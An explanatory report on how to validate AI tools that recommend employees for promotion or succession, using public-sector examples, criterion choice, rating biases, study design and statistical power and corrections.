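# Testing AI promotion and succession recommendations by employee selection standards

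## What AI promotion tools do and what it means to validate one

An AI promotion tool is software that helps an employer decide which of its own people to promote. It uses machine learning, so its rules come from patterns in past examples rather than from a programmer. Armed forces and civil services have begun to try such tools because they review enormous numbers of files for promotion. A board, the panel of officials that reviews records and recommends people for promotion or command, may have to read thousands of files in a few weeks, many of them for people with no real chance of being selected. A model can process the same files in hours.

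Speed is easy to measure, but it is harder to find out whether the people the model ranks highest would do the higher job best. Work psychologists call this second inquiry validation. They apply it to any selection procedure, meaning any test, score, ranking or review an employer uses to decide whom to hire or promote. Interviews and board votes are selection procedures, and so is an algorithm's recommendation, whether or not a human signs off on it.

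### One recommendation, from file to board

A hypothetical agency has team leader posts to fill and 400 eligible employees, 300 in demographic group A and 100 in group B. It runs a tool over all 400 files, and the tool recommends 74 people, 60 from group A and 14 from group B.

One of the 74 is a caseworker with six years' service. The tool takes in her personnel record, which lists her posts, dates, courses, qualifications and awards, and her annual evaluations, which contain ratings and a few paragraphs by her supervisor. The agency may also have skills data, some of which she entered herself and some of which other software inferred from her job history. The tool turns all of this into numbers. Some items, such as years in grade, are numbers already. A language model converts the supervisor's paragraphs into long lists of numbers that represent the wording, so that similar texts get similar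 numbers.

The model then combines the numbers into a single score, say 0.81. To set how much each number counts, the developers gave the model the files of past employees with a known outcome for each, and adjusted its weights until its scores matched those outcomes as closely as possible. What her 0.81 means therefore depends on the outcome they chose. If it was "got promoted", the score estimates whether earlier boards would have promoted someone with a file like hers. If it was a later rating as a team leader, the score forecasts how somebody would rate her in the job.

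Last, the agency sorts the 400 scores and sends the top 74 names to a board. The tool is advisory if the members read all 400 files and treat the list as one input among several. If they read only the 74 files, the score alone decides the outcome for the other 326 people.

The US Navy's Project Compass works in much the same way, suggesting next assignments to enlisted sailors. According to MyNavyHR, the service's personnel site, it uses each sailor's qualifications, experience and stated preferences to give every open post a match score. It then emails the sailor a list before the application round opens, with up to 14 posts where confidence in the match is high and as few as three where it is low. The sailor may ignore the list, and a detailer, the official who assigns sailors to posts, makes the decision. The Navy warns that out-of-date preferences produce worse lists, and a sailor who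 corrects them has to wait until the next round for a new one. In some specialties the Navy links advancement to particular posts, and there Compass can recommend posts at the next paygrade up, so it begins to work as a promotion tool.

Records are also messier than the caseworker's file. For *Modernizing Department of Defense Civilian Human Resources*, a report on the US Defense Department's civilian workforce of more than 770,000, Crosby, Thompson and colleagues interviewed six officials, which they acknowledge is a small group. One official described many separate systems, each probably with its own data standard. Another had attended regular meetings for years to get the right data and clean it up. A model trained on such records also learns from their gaps.

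### Promotion, succession and hiring

A promotion recommendation is a score, ranking or shortlist for a specific higher post or grade that the employer is filling now. A succession recommendation is a forecast of who could fill a senior post in future, and employers often use it to decide who gets training and assignments. Canada's military has separate rules for the two. An instruction on its most senior non-commissioned members defines succession planning as a process that identifies and develops people with the character, competence and commitment to keep critical leadership roles filled (Canadian Armed Forces, 2025). For promotion, the military selects members by their relative standing on a comparative list.

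Promotion recommendations and succession forecasts need different evidence. An agency can check a promotion recommendation within a year or two, once the new team leaders have some record in the job. A succession forecast may take a decade to check, and by then it has affected the outcome, because the people on the list got the command course and the good assignments. If they do well, the course may be the reason. Crosby and colleagues outline a tool that would suggest leadership training and projects to a cybersecurity specialist by analyzing the careers of past employees who had moved into leadership. Such a tool would shape the field of candidates long before a promotion board met.

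Hiring differs from both, which matters because much of the research on AI selection tools concerns hiring. An employer knows little about job applicants beyond their résumés and test results, but it has files on candidates for promotion going back years. These files give the model more data, but they can also bias its recommendations, since much of a file consists of opinions written by supervisors who may have wanted the employee to get promoted.

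Promotion also moves the caseworker into a different job. Her file records casework, but a team leader assigns cases, corrects other people's work and deals with colleagues who turn up late. The caseworker may have done none of this, so six years of data can include almost no direct observation of what the agency wants to predict.

### Three kinds of validity evidence

Evidence that a selection procedure works comes in three kinds, and an agency defending its choice of team leaders would gather each differently.

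Criterion validity is evidence that scores on a procedure are correlated with a measure of job performance, called the criterion. Here the agency could take everyone it promoted to team leader in the past three years and compare the score each person had before promotion with a structured rating of their leadership, which their manager fills in after a year. The result is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, the scores don't help predict the ratings, and at 1, the ratings rise in exact step with the scores.

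Content validity is evidence that a procedure samples the actual work of the job. The agency could give each candidate a week's caseload and five staff, one of them on leave, and ask for a plan. The candidate could then meet with an actor playing a colleague whose work has slipped. The case for this exercise rests on a job analysis, which is a systematic study of what team leaders do, and on how closely the exercise resembles the most important parts of the job. It doesn't require a correlation. Few AI promotion tools can be validated this way, because a score computed from old evaluations of casework is not a sample of leading a team.

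Construct validity is evidence that a procedure measures the trait it claims to measure, and that the trait matters for the job. Suppose the tool gives a "leadership potential" score. The agency would check whether that score rises and falls with other measures of leadership, such as colleagues' ratings or results in the caseload exercise. It would also check whether the score stays the same when something irrelevant changes, for instance when a more fluent supervisor describes the same year's work. It would still have to show that people with more of the trait make better team leaders. The score's name is not evidence of any of this, though it is easy to read it that way.

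Validating a model trained on personnel records depends mainly on criterion validity, which means checking its predictions against performance in the higher job. The case for using the model is that it predicts performance, since nobody designed its inputs to resemble the job or based its weights on a theory of leadership.

These three kinds of evidence became a common standard in US employment regulation through the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice adopted the guidelines. Until then, federal agencies had used different sets of rules. The legal pressure dated from 1971, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* against a power company that had required diplomas and test scores for entry to its better-paid departments. This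 kept out Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance.

The Guidelines followed the same logic. If a procedure had adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another, the employer had to remove the gap or justify the procedure, normally by validating it. The Guidelines covered promotion as well as hiring, and also selection for training that led to promotion, so they could apply to a succession list. An employer could not rely mainly on content validity for a procedure that claimed to measure a trait such as leadership, so a leadership score needed other evidence as well. US law on adverse impact changed sharply in 2026, but an agency that wants to know whether its tool works needs the same evidence regardless of the law.

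### What public bodies do with AI in promotion

Some of the tools now used in government score people, and others only handle paperwork. A tool is a selection procedure and needs validating if its output ranks candidates or removes some of them before a human looks. Software that fetches documents or fills in forms needs checking for errors, but it makes no prediction about anyone. Officials' descriptions often don't make clear which kind of tool they mean.

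Of the publicly known uses of AI in promotion, the US Army's goes furthest. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* covers a pilot for boards that consider enlisted soldiers, which Army officials described at a conference in the autumn of 2025. An Army-built algorithm checks whether soldiers meet prerequisites such as schooling and job history, and automatically scores their evaluation reports. Maj. Gen. Hope Rampy, who commands the Army's Human Resources Command, said the Army wanted the change because boards had to give a merit score even to soldiers who were not competitive. Col. Tom Malejko, the command's chief talent analytics officer, said that humans would be able to override the computer at each step, and that the Army would need new authority from Congress before it could use AI this way for officers.

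The pilot does paperwork, such as checking whether a soldier has completed a required course, but it also makes a prediction when it decides from a scored evaluation that a soldier is "not competitive." DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* (2023) describes another model, which the Army has used to screen officers' files for its battalion command assessment. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, predicted Air Force promotions from the text of performance reports.

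The Air Force experiment is harder to classify. On May 8, 2026, Chief Master Sergeant of the Air Force David Wolfe, the service's senior enlisted leader, spoke at a public event about a new "AI Action Team", which had grown from about 30 people to about 100. According to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026), he said one new use of AI was to screen and rank candidates for promotion boards. He also said that the service was "not letting AI pick" officers and was automating background work to make records easier for human board members to see.

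Those two descriptions do not fit together well. Software that ranks candidates is scoring people, even if the board makes the final decision, while software that only makes the same documents easier to read is a paperwork tool. MyBaseGuide's *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*, a commentary by the retired colonel Mickey Addison, interprets it as a paperwork tool. But Addison noted that the Air Force Personnel Center had issued no formal statement on the experiment, so his account is an informed guess. The service could settle the matter by saying whether the software decides the order in which board members see the files and whether any files never reach them.

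The State Department uses AI at a different point in the process. Its Foreign Service Selection Boards recommend diplomats for promotion. In June 2025 Satter and Pamuk of Reuters reported on a cable announcing that StateChat, the department's in-house chatbot, would choose the boards' members using employees' skill codes and grades. Staff would then screen its list for disciplinary and security problems. A spokesperson said that the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI".

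So StateChat does not score candidates, but it helps decide who judges them. Anyone who later treats board scores as a measure of merit would need to know how the department chose the board members. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had already found that the department did not fully document this, and that members of historically disadvantaged ethnic groups and people with disabilities were underrepresented on the boards. By law, the boards should include a substantial number of women and members of minority groups. The cable did not mention either group, and the diplomats' professional association asked the department how it meant to comply.

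Outside the United States, Indonesia has a large example of the paperwork kind. In its performance report for 2025, BKN (2026), the national civil service agency, lists a pilot of automatic rank promotion and automatic pension decisions in 45 government bodies, alongside a move to twelve promotion rounds a year. BKN describes this as automation and does not claim to use AI. Where such software applies fixed rules, such as time in rank, it makes no forecast to validate, so the only thing to check is whether it applies the rules correctly.

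In Australia the idea is still a proposal. The Cove's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Streamline Army Processes*, an article on an Australian Army website, proposes that AI take in, compare and consolidate appraisals from different years and supervisors for selection boards. Such a tool would not fit neatly into either of the two categories. Condensing ten appraisals into a paragraph means choosing what the board reads, and that choice could help one candidate and hurt another even if the tool produces no score.

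The US Army is also buying paperwork tools. *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) reports an announcement by the software company Salesforce that the Defense Department and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its AI agents for work with sensitive information. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

People can lose promotions because of paperwork errors. In July 2026 the Air Force withdrew 135 promotions after an administrative mistake. *'Hard for everyone'* (Jowers, 2026) reported that officials blamed human error and said AI had played no part. Software that lost a course certificate could do the same harm, and an eligibility filter removes a candidate just as a low score does.

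The Navy's Project Compass is one of the few of these systems for which officials have offered results. DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* (2026) reports that Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy for manpower and reserve affairs, described a 40 percent increase in the number of sailors who decided to stay for a second term. He credited the personal attention and said the Navy would expand the pilot once it had validated its efficacy. A month later, an official said in Military Times' *AI-powered tool helps Navy talk thousands of sailors out of leaving* (2026) that sailors who got the pilot's emails applied for three jobs on average, compared with two for sailors who did not. He hoped this would lead to better pairings.

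A personnel office can reasonably want these results, although sailors who got the emails may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the software. But retention and application counts measure whether sailors liked the service. A sailor can stay in the Navy, apply for more posts and still do badly in the one he gets. If the invented agency found that its 74 recommended employees were happier and less likely to resign, it would have useful information about morale but still wouldn't know how well they lead a team.

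## Choosing a measure of performance in the higher job

Validation starts with a description of good work in the higher job, and the model comes in only after someone has decided how to recognise that work. Retention and application counts are attractive to a personnel office because it already has them, but choosing them for that reason reverses this order.

Choosing the measure comes first because it determines what any correlation means. If the hypothetical agency compares its tool's scores with the number of cases each new team leader's unit closes, and then with her staff's opinion of her, it may find a correlation of 0.3 with cases closed and 0 with staff opinion. Somebody has to decide which of these the agency wants from its team leaders before seeing the correlations, because a developer who can choose among six measures afterwards can usually find one that makes the model look good.

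### From the job to the measure

Choosing a measure begins with a job analysis of the target post. An analyst watches team leaders, interviews them and their managers, and breaks the job down into tasks. People who know the job then rate each task for how often it comes up and how much harm results from doing it badly. The harm rating matters more. A team leader may have to take a caseworker off a file over a conflict of interest only once a year, but a mistake there can end up in court.

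Suppose the analysis leaves four critical duties to measure: allocating cases, checking the quality of decisions, dealing with a colleague whose work has slipped, and training new staff. The case system records how long urgent files wait before someone picks them up, which reflects allocation. For quality, reviewers from another office can decide a random sample of the team's cases again without seeing the original decisions. The error rates of new staff after six months give some idea of their training. Dealing with a struggling colleague happens mostly in conversation and leaves few records, so the agency will have to ask people who saw it.

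Next the agency checks that each measure is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives much the same result. If two reviewers look at the same twenty cases and disagree about nine, the team's error rate depends on which reviewer it gets. An unreliable measure pulls correlations towards zero, so a good tool can look useless.

The requirements in the Uniform Guidelines were much the same. Criteria had to represent important work behaviours or outcomes, and an employer could skip the full job analysis only for measures it could show were important, such as error rates or absenteeism.

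### Contamination and deficiency

Criterion contamination occurs when something other than performance affects the performance measure. Wagner (2026), in *‘It’s The Price is Right’*, reported a whistleblower's allegation that US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides immigration applications, forced its staff ratings into a set distribution in 2025, months before the government lifted its ban on the practice. If the allegation is right, a quota lowered some employees' ratings, and a researcher who used those ratings to validate a promotion tool would mistake the drop for worse work.

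Contamination of that sort mostly weakens correlations. It does more damage when the same influence affects both the tool and the measure, because it then creates a spurious correlation. A manager who likes the caseworker may write her glowing evaluations, which the tool reads, and later rate her highly as team leader. The tool then seems to have predicted her performance when it has only predicted her manager's opinion. Something similar happens if the manager knows that the tool scored her 0.81 and rates her accordingly. The agency should therefore get the later rating from someone who neither wrote the file nor saw the score.

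Criterion deficiency occurs when a performance measure leaves out important parts of the job. A count of closed cases is deficient because a team leader can raise it by approving weak files and putting off training.

Formal evaluations can be deficient too. GAO's *Military Officer Performance* (2024) compared four services' evaluation systems, which cover about 215,000 active duty officers, with 11 key practices. In three of the four, policy neither tied officers' performance expectations to the organization's goals nor told raters to do so. An officer in one of those services could earn excellent reports for work that is not what the service most needs. GAO also recommended that all four services draw up a plan to evaluate their systems, so a service would need to check its officer reports before using them as its criterion.

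### Supervisor ratings

For many public jobs, a supervisor's rating is the only measure that covers most of the work. Researchers judge the reliability of these ratings by asking two supervisors to rate the same person and correlating their answers. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt put the average correlation at 0.52 in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (1996), and researchers used that figure for decades. In a newer meta-analysis of 132 samples, *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), Zhou, Sackett and colleagues found an average of 0.65, partly because their method stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. They found 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and 0.57 for managerial ones, and advised against using a single average for all jobs.

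The managerial reliability figure, 0.57, is the relevant one for team leaders. At that reliability, even a tool that predicted true performance perfectly would correlate only about 0.75 with one supervisor's rating, though researchers can correct for this statistically. If two supervisors rate each team leader independently and the agency averages their ratings, reliability rises to about 0.73. This takes little extra effort where two people know the work well enough.

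Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued that two raters often see different parts of a person's job, so some of the disagreement between their ratings is information rather than error. That seems right for a team leader whose manager reads her statistics while a deputy sits in on her meetings. But the agency still can't tell from one rating which part of her job the rater saw.

Until 2021 the US Marine Corps gave its junior enlisted Marines one mark for proficiency in their duties and another for conduct. Both counted towards promotion, along with rifle scores, fitness tests, self-education and time served. Larger (2017), in *Effectiveness of the Marine Corps’ Junior Enlisted Performance Evaluation System*, analyzed the records of 360,690 Marines who were lance corporals or corporals (paygrades E3 and E4) between 2006 and 2016. He found that the marks were inconsistent between raters. He also used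 factor analysis, which looks for the few underlying dimensions behind many measures, and found that the proficiency and conduct marks capture essentially the same kind of performance. Yet the marks predicted future performance better than anything else in the promotion score.

An opinion that varies from rater to rater thus did better than a rifle score, which is far more exact but covers only one skill. Larger recommended that the Corps keep the marks and redefine them. In 2021 the Corps replaced them with the Junior Enlisted Performance Evaluation System, so his results aren't evidence that the current ratings are valid. The old marks could still serve as the criterion for testing a promotion tool on records from before the change, as long as nobody treats the two marks as separate evidence of skill and character.

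Agreement between raters is also not enough by itself. GAO's *Foreign Service Promotions* (2024) reports that the State Department has given its Foreign Service boards a scoring rubric, after a 2022 survey found that employees perceived a lack of fairness and objectivity in the promotion process. A shared rubric should bring board members' scores closer together, but the members all read the same file, so if it is misleading they can agree and all be wrong. GAO reviewed the process and the make-up of the boards, but did not test whether the diplomats with the highest scores did better after promotion.

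### Leniency

Supervisors also rate generously. *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026), a proposed rule from the US government's Office of Personnel Management (OPM), reports that across fiscal years 2022 to 2024, about 64.4 percent of the employees it covers who were rated on a five-level scale were in the top two levels, and 0.5 percent were below "Fully Successful". OPM blames supervisors who want to avoid awkward conversations or a formal grievance.

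A high average rating does not prove leniency, since agencies choose their staff and most competent people should meet a standard called "Fully Successful". The purpose of a rating does seem to affect leniency, though. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) pooled earlier studies and found that ratings for administrative purposes such as pay and promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. An agency can take advantage of this by collecting a separate, confidential rating of each new team leader that affects nobody's career.

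Differences in leniency between supervisors hurt validation most, because two equally good team leaders then get different ratings. The armed forces have long tried to deal with this. According to GAO, the Navy limits how many "early promote" and "must promote" recommendations a commanding officer can give. The Marine Corps grades officers from one to seven on 14 attributes and keeps a running average of all the grades each senior has given to officers of a particular rank. A 4.5 from someone whose average is 3.8 is then worth more than a 4.5 from someone whose average is 4.6. The drawback is that excellent officers will look ordinary if their senior has always commanded excellent officers, because his average will be high.

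### What forced distribution does to a rating

A forced distribution, which OPM prefers to call a standardized distribution, sets the share of employees who may receive each rating. A well-known private-sector version, from the General Electric executive Jack Welch, put 20 percent at the top, 70 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the bottom. In 1995 OPM considered lifting a longstanding federal ban on the practice for ordinary civil servants, but decided that forced distributions were incompatible with effective performance management.

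It has now reversed that decision. Kupor (2026), in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*, told agencies that from August 6, 2026 OPM could require and enforce a distribution of ratings across government. So far the government has limited only the two highest levels, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*. Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) quoted OPM calling the 40% figure "a ceiling, not a target". Cowing (2026), in *NASA FY26 Performance Expectations and Standards*, published the full text of a memo telling NASA staff that managers would calibrate ratings office by office and rebalance them where necessary.

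The statistical argument for capping the top two levels at 40 percent of employees is that it spreads the ratings out. If every team leader gets a 5, the ratings can't correlate with anything. Whether the cap adds spread depends on an agency's current ratings. In fiscal 2024, in agencies on a four-level scale, OPM counted 55.4 percent of employees at the top level and 34.2 percent at the next. That gives a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, of about 0.68 of a level. If those agencies used the full 40 percent, split it evenly between the top two levels and put everyone else at Level 3, the standard deviation would rise to 0.80. In agencies on the five-level scale, where 42.7 percent were at the top and 21.7 percent at the next level, the same change would mostly move employees from the top levels down to Level 3, reducing the standard deviation from about 0.90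 to 0.80.

The cap also makes a rating depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose an office with ten team leaders may give four high ratings. If seven of the ten are excellent, three of them get a Level 3, while an office with the same limit but only two excellent leaders can also give high ratings to two middling ones. OPM's *Questions and Answers on 5 CFR part 430, subpart B Final Regulations* explains that compliance with the cap is measured across the whole agency, not office by office. Agencies still have to compare people within some group, and OPM's *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026) lets them choose the whole agency, a component, an occupation, a band of grades, or a mixture. The same year's work could earn a Level 4 under one choice and a Level 3 under another. The manual lists "occupational inequities" as a risk of comparing people across the whole agency and inconsistent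 standards as a risk of comparing them within components.

FEDmanager reported that the American Federation of Government Employees, a union, objected that the system would rate employees against one another and not on their ability. Whether that is fair for pay is debatable, but it also limits validation. Suppose the agency rates its team leaders only against one another, and its tool selects a far better group this year than last. No more of them can get high ratings than before. The ratings may still show whether high scorers outperformed low scorers within the group, but they can't show that the tool chose better leaders than the old board did.

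Preliminary ratings partly avoid this problem. In its questions and answers, OPM tells supervisors to give a preliminary rating without regard to the caps, which a calibration panel then adjusts. An agency that wants a usable criterion should keep the preliminary rating and a note of the pool. The preliminary rating may also be distorted, since Heckman (2026), in *‘A rushed and complicated system.’*, described managers playing a numbers game under the new limit. Ratings can also affect the work they are supposed to measure. Heckman (2026), in *IRS says it needs top performers*, reported that one division of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, warned staff against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if their ratings fell.

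### Why current performance can mislead

An agency short of data on team leaders may be tempted to use its more plentiful data on how well people did as caseworkers. Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull made fun of promoting people on that basis in 1969 with the Peter Principle, the idea that organizations promote people for doing well until they reach a job they do badly.

Benson, Li and Shue tested the idea on sales workers in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019). Sales work suits the question because firms record workers' results before and after promotion to manager. An earlier version of the paper covered 53,035 sales workers at 214 American companies from 2005 to 2011, of whom 1,531 became sales managers; the published version uses 131 firms. The researchers judged managers by their subordinates' sales and how those sales changed when a new manager took over.

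Firms tended to promote their best salespeople. In the earlier version, doubling a worker's sales raised the chance of promotion by about 14 percent. Among those who became managers, however, a doubling of prior sales was associated with a fall of about 7.5 percent in each subordinate's sales. Workers who had collaborated with colleagues on sales tended to be better managers, but firms gave this experience too little weight.

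The pattern suggests that firms hold star sellers to a lower standard for promotion, because a firm that weighed everything correctly would see no such pattern among its new managers. It does not mean that selling well makes someone a bad manager. The study could observe only the people whom firms promoted, and a mediocre seller who got the job probably had some other quality that the firm had noticed. The researchers also allow that the lower standard could be rational if the hope of promotion makes everyone sell harder.

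Sales is a private-sector job with a clear measure of performance, and the result may not carry over to a benefits office or a rifle squad. Among the Marines Larger studied, by contrast, marks in the current grade were the best available predictor of later performance. The results may differ because a corporal still does much of what a lance corporal does, whereas a sales manager mostly stops selling. A job analysis of the caseworker and team leader posts would show how much they overlap. The less they do, the less an agency should accept good casework as a proxy for good leadership.

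### Other measures for public managers

Benson, Li and Shue judged managers by their teams' results, and public bodies can do the same. But a public manager inherits her staff, caseload and district, so a team leader who takes over an understaffed office in a recession will look worse than she is. The agency can compare each team's results with its own past results, or compare how the same staff perform as they move between leaders, although neither comparison will be precise with twenty team leaders.

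People can also falsify results, particularly when their own appraisals depend on them. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined waiting times at the department's hospital system in Phoenix. Official data showed that a sample of 226 veterans waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the real average was 115 days. The local leadership had understated waiting times in its own performance appraisals, which counted towards awards and pay. A model validated on those appraisals would have learned to recommend managers who were good at hiding long waits.

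Subordinates see things that a manager's boss doesn't, including how she handles a colleague whose work has slipped. A single subordinate's rating is unreliable, however. *Psychometric Properties of Multisource Performance Ratings* (Conway and Huffcutt, 1997) reports an average correlation of 0.30 between two subordinates' ratings of the same person. But a manager usually has several subordinates, and the average of five such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.68, higher than a single supervisor's. Bias is a more serious problem. Staff may mark down a leader who sends bad work back, and they won't be frank if she can work out who wrote what.

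A work sample reduces the reliance on opinion. Some months after promotion, every new team leader could work through the same simulated week, and trained assessors would score the result. Because everyone faces the same conditions, the staff and district a leader happens to have don't affect the score. The weakness is that people try harder when they know someone is watching. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) compared supermarket cashiers' speed in a short test with their usual speed at the till and found only a weak relation between the two. A simulated week shows whether a team leader can hold a difficult conversation, but her staff are better placed to report whether she does so in practice.

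These measures have different flaws, so an agency learns more from two or three of them than from the best one alone. If the tool's scores correlate with the supervisor's rating but not with the reviewers' error rates or the subordinates' average rating, favouritism or a well-written file is a likely explanation.

### Succession forecasts

Testing a succession forecast requires the same measures in a senior post, which few people will reach. If the agency forecasts which of its 400 employees could run a regional office, and five of them get the chance in the next decade, it will have too few outcomes for any useful correlation. Agencies with similar posts could pool their results. They could also check the forecast in stages, beginning with performance as a team leader, but the sales study gives reason not to treat success at one level as proof of readiness for the next.

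The measure is likely to change before a forecast can be tested. The Air Force altered its evaluation system in 2022, and the Space Force was building its own at the time of the GAO review. US civilian agencies must stop using Level 2 ratings by January 2027. A forecast made in 2026 may have to be tested against 2036 ratings on a scale that does not exist yet.

Armed forces have the most reason to test their forecasts against later performance in the senior post, because they generally can't hire a colonel from outside if the forecasts are wrong. They would have to store each forecast now, with the version of the model that made it and a job analysis of the senior post, and keep later selection boards from seeing the score.

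## Measuring whether recommendations predict performance

Once the agency has a measure of good team leadership, it can calculate the correlation between that measure and the tool's scores. Collecting accurate data on both takes more care than the calculation, and a single round of promotions produces surprisingly little of it.

### Running the study

The agency first saves the exact version of the model and writes down which measure of performance it will use, when it will collect the data and how it will analyze the results. It then runs that version on all 400 files and gives the scores to one analyst, who shows them to nobody. The board reads the files and promotes 74 people, as it would have without the tool. After a year, someone who has not seen the scores and did not write the old evaluations rates each new team leader. The analyst then correlates the scores with the ratings.

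Hiding the scores from the board matters as much as hiding them from the raters. A board that saw them would promote mostly high scorers, leaving few promoted low scorers whose performance could be compared with theirs. Managers who saw the scores might also give high scorers the best-staffed teams, so the scores would partly cause the success they were supposed to predict.

Some people will leave their roles during the year. If the agency moves a struggling team leader back to casework after seven months and nobody rates him, the study loses one of its most informative cases. His manager should therefore fill in the rating form when he leaves the role.

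Work psychologists call this a predictive design, because the scores exist before the performance does. A concurrent design uses current job holders, so the agency would run the tool on its existing team leaders, ask for ratings the same month and have an answer within weeks. According to *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), about 80 percent of the studies in the research summaries it reviewed are concurrent.

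Concurrent studies of a test have a fairly mild drawback because job holders have less reason than candidates to try hard or polish their answers. Concurrent studies of a tool that reads personnel files have a more serious one. A current team leader's file contains evaluations of her work in that job, so the tool can "predict" her performance by reading them. To prevent this, the agency would have to cut off every file at the date of promotion. The study would also leave out team leaders who did so badly that they no longer hold the job.

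An agency with good archives can avoid the wait by scoring old files. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, did this with hiring data on 10,765 sales agents at a large American insurance company that used a scoring system from Shafiq's own firm. The 7,142 agents who joined before 2025 did so before managers had any scores, so scores computed for them afterwards could not have influenced anyone. Shafiq analyzed them separately from the 2025 recruits, and kept the scores managers saw separate from the current model's scores for the same people. Shafiq set a waiting period of 122 days, because 90 percent of the agents who reached the company's first sales target did so within that time, and left out newer recruits who had not yet reached it. Scoring old files is a fair test only if the developers never trained the model on those people.

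### Testing on people the model has not seen

A model with enough adjustable weights can fit its training examples almost perfectly, partly by memorizing coincidences. If three of the best past team leaders happened to work in the same district office, the model may give that office a high weight, even though working there doesn't help predict how well the next person will lead. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other people.

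The risk of chance findings grows with the number of inputs. Shafiq tested 3,597 résumé keywords against sales, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about 180 of them would have appeared to predict sales by chance alone. With a threshold strict enough to account for this, 30 keywords predicted failure and none predicted success.

Developers can test a model on people whose data they set aside before training. Allen, Affourtit and Reddock (2020), in *The Machines Aren't Taking Over (Yet)*, used data on 202 employees of an American telecommunications company, each with scores on 20 behavioral scales and a supervisor's rating. They built each model on a random 70 percent of the employees, tested it on the other 30 percent, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. Predictions from ordinary regression, which gives each scale a fixed weight and adds up the results, had an average correlation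 of 0.17 with the held-out employees' ratings. A score from the six most predictive scales had a correlation of 0.16. A random forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees, had a correlation of only 0.06.

The study also tested "top performer" profiles, which score people by their resemblance to a handful of star employees. These predicted poorly, with average correlations between −0.08 and 0.09. Even for regression, the result typically changed by about 0.10 from one random split of the data to the next, so a good result that a vendor reports from a single split may be due to luck.

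Randomly splitting employees into training and test data is too easy a test for a promotion tool. If a supervisor's staff are in both sets, the model can learn that supervisor's favorite phrases and do well by recognizing them. The agency should hold out whole offices, or train on earlier promotion rounds and test on the latest, because it will use the tool on future rounds.

### What 74 promotions can show

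Suppose the analyst finds a correlation of 0.20 between the scores and the ratings. To see how far luck could have moved that figure, statisticians use the Fisher transformation, which puts correlations on a scale where random errors follow a bell curve of known width:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

Under the Fisher transformation, a correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.203, and a sample of 74 people gives a standard error of 1/√(74 − 3), or 0.119. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.030 to 0.435, which converts back to a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.03 to 0.41. The tool may therefore have no predictive value, or it may predict performance about as well as the best selection procedures psychologists know of.

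The agency could have seen this coming by calculating the study's power, which is the chance that it detects a correlation that really exists. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of 74 people has only about a 40% chance of a statistically significant result. For the conventional 80%, the number of people needed is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]² + 3

which comes to about 194 people, or nearly three rounds of promotions. A true correlation of 0.30 would take only 85 people, and one of 0.10 would take 783.

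Small studies can also exaggerate how well recommendations predict performance. With 74 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.20, every significant result in the right direction is an overestimate, and vendors are most likely to advertise these results. A nonsignificant result from a study this small doesn't prove that the tool fails. Reporting the confidence interval is more honest in both cases because it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

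Underpowered validation studies are an old problem. Allen and colleagues cite a 1976 estimate that the average study had 68 people and a 50% chance of detecting validity where it existed. A more recent survey of the literature found average samples of 158 to 202 people, depending on the type of predictor.

### Correcting the correlation

Even a study of 10,000 promotions would probably understate how well the tool works. One reason is that ratings are unreliable. The correction for this divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability:

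corrected r = r / √reliability

If the reliability is 0.60, a little above the average for managers in recent research, 0.20 becomes 0.20 / 0.775, or 0.26.

The other reason is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when outcomes are seen only for the people who were selected. The board and the tool read the same files, so the people the board promoted will mostly have had high scores, and small differences among high scorers can't explain much. The size of the effect depends on u, the standard deviation of the scores among the people promoted divided by the standard deviation among all the candidates. Say these are 0.14 and 0.20, so that u is 0.70. The standard formula is

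corrected r = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

and it turns 0.26 into about 0.36. Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for reliability first, since the agency can measure reliability only among the people it promoted.

The two corrections raise the correlation from an observed 0.20 to 0.36 without adding any information about the tool. They also widen the 95% interval, which now runs from −0.06 to 0.67. The corrected correlation depends heavily on the two numbers the analyst enters, as these results for an observed correlation of 0.20 show.

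| Ratio of standard deviations (u) | Reliability 0.73 | Reliability 0.60 | Reliability 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no restriction) | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

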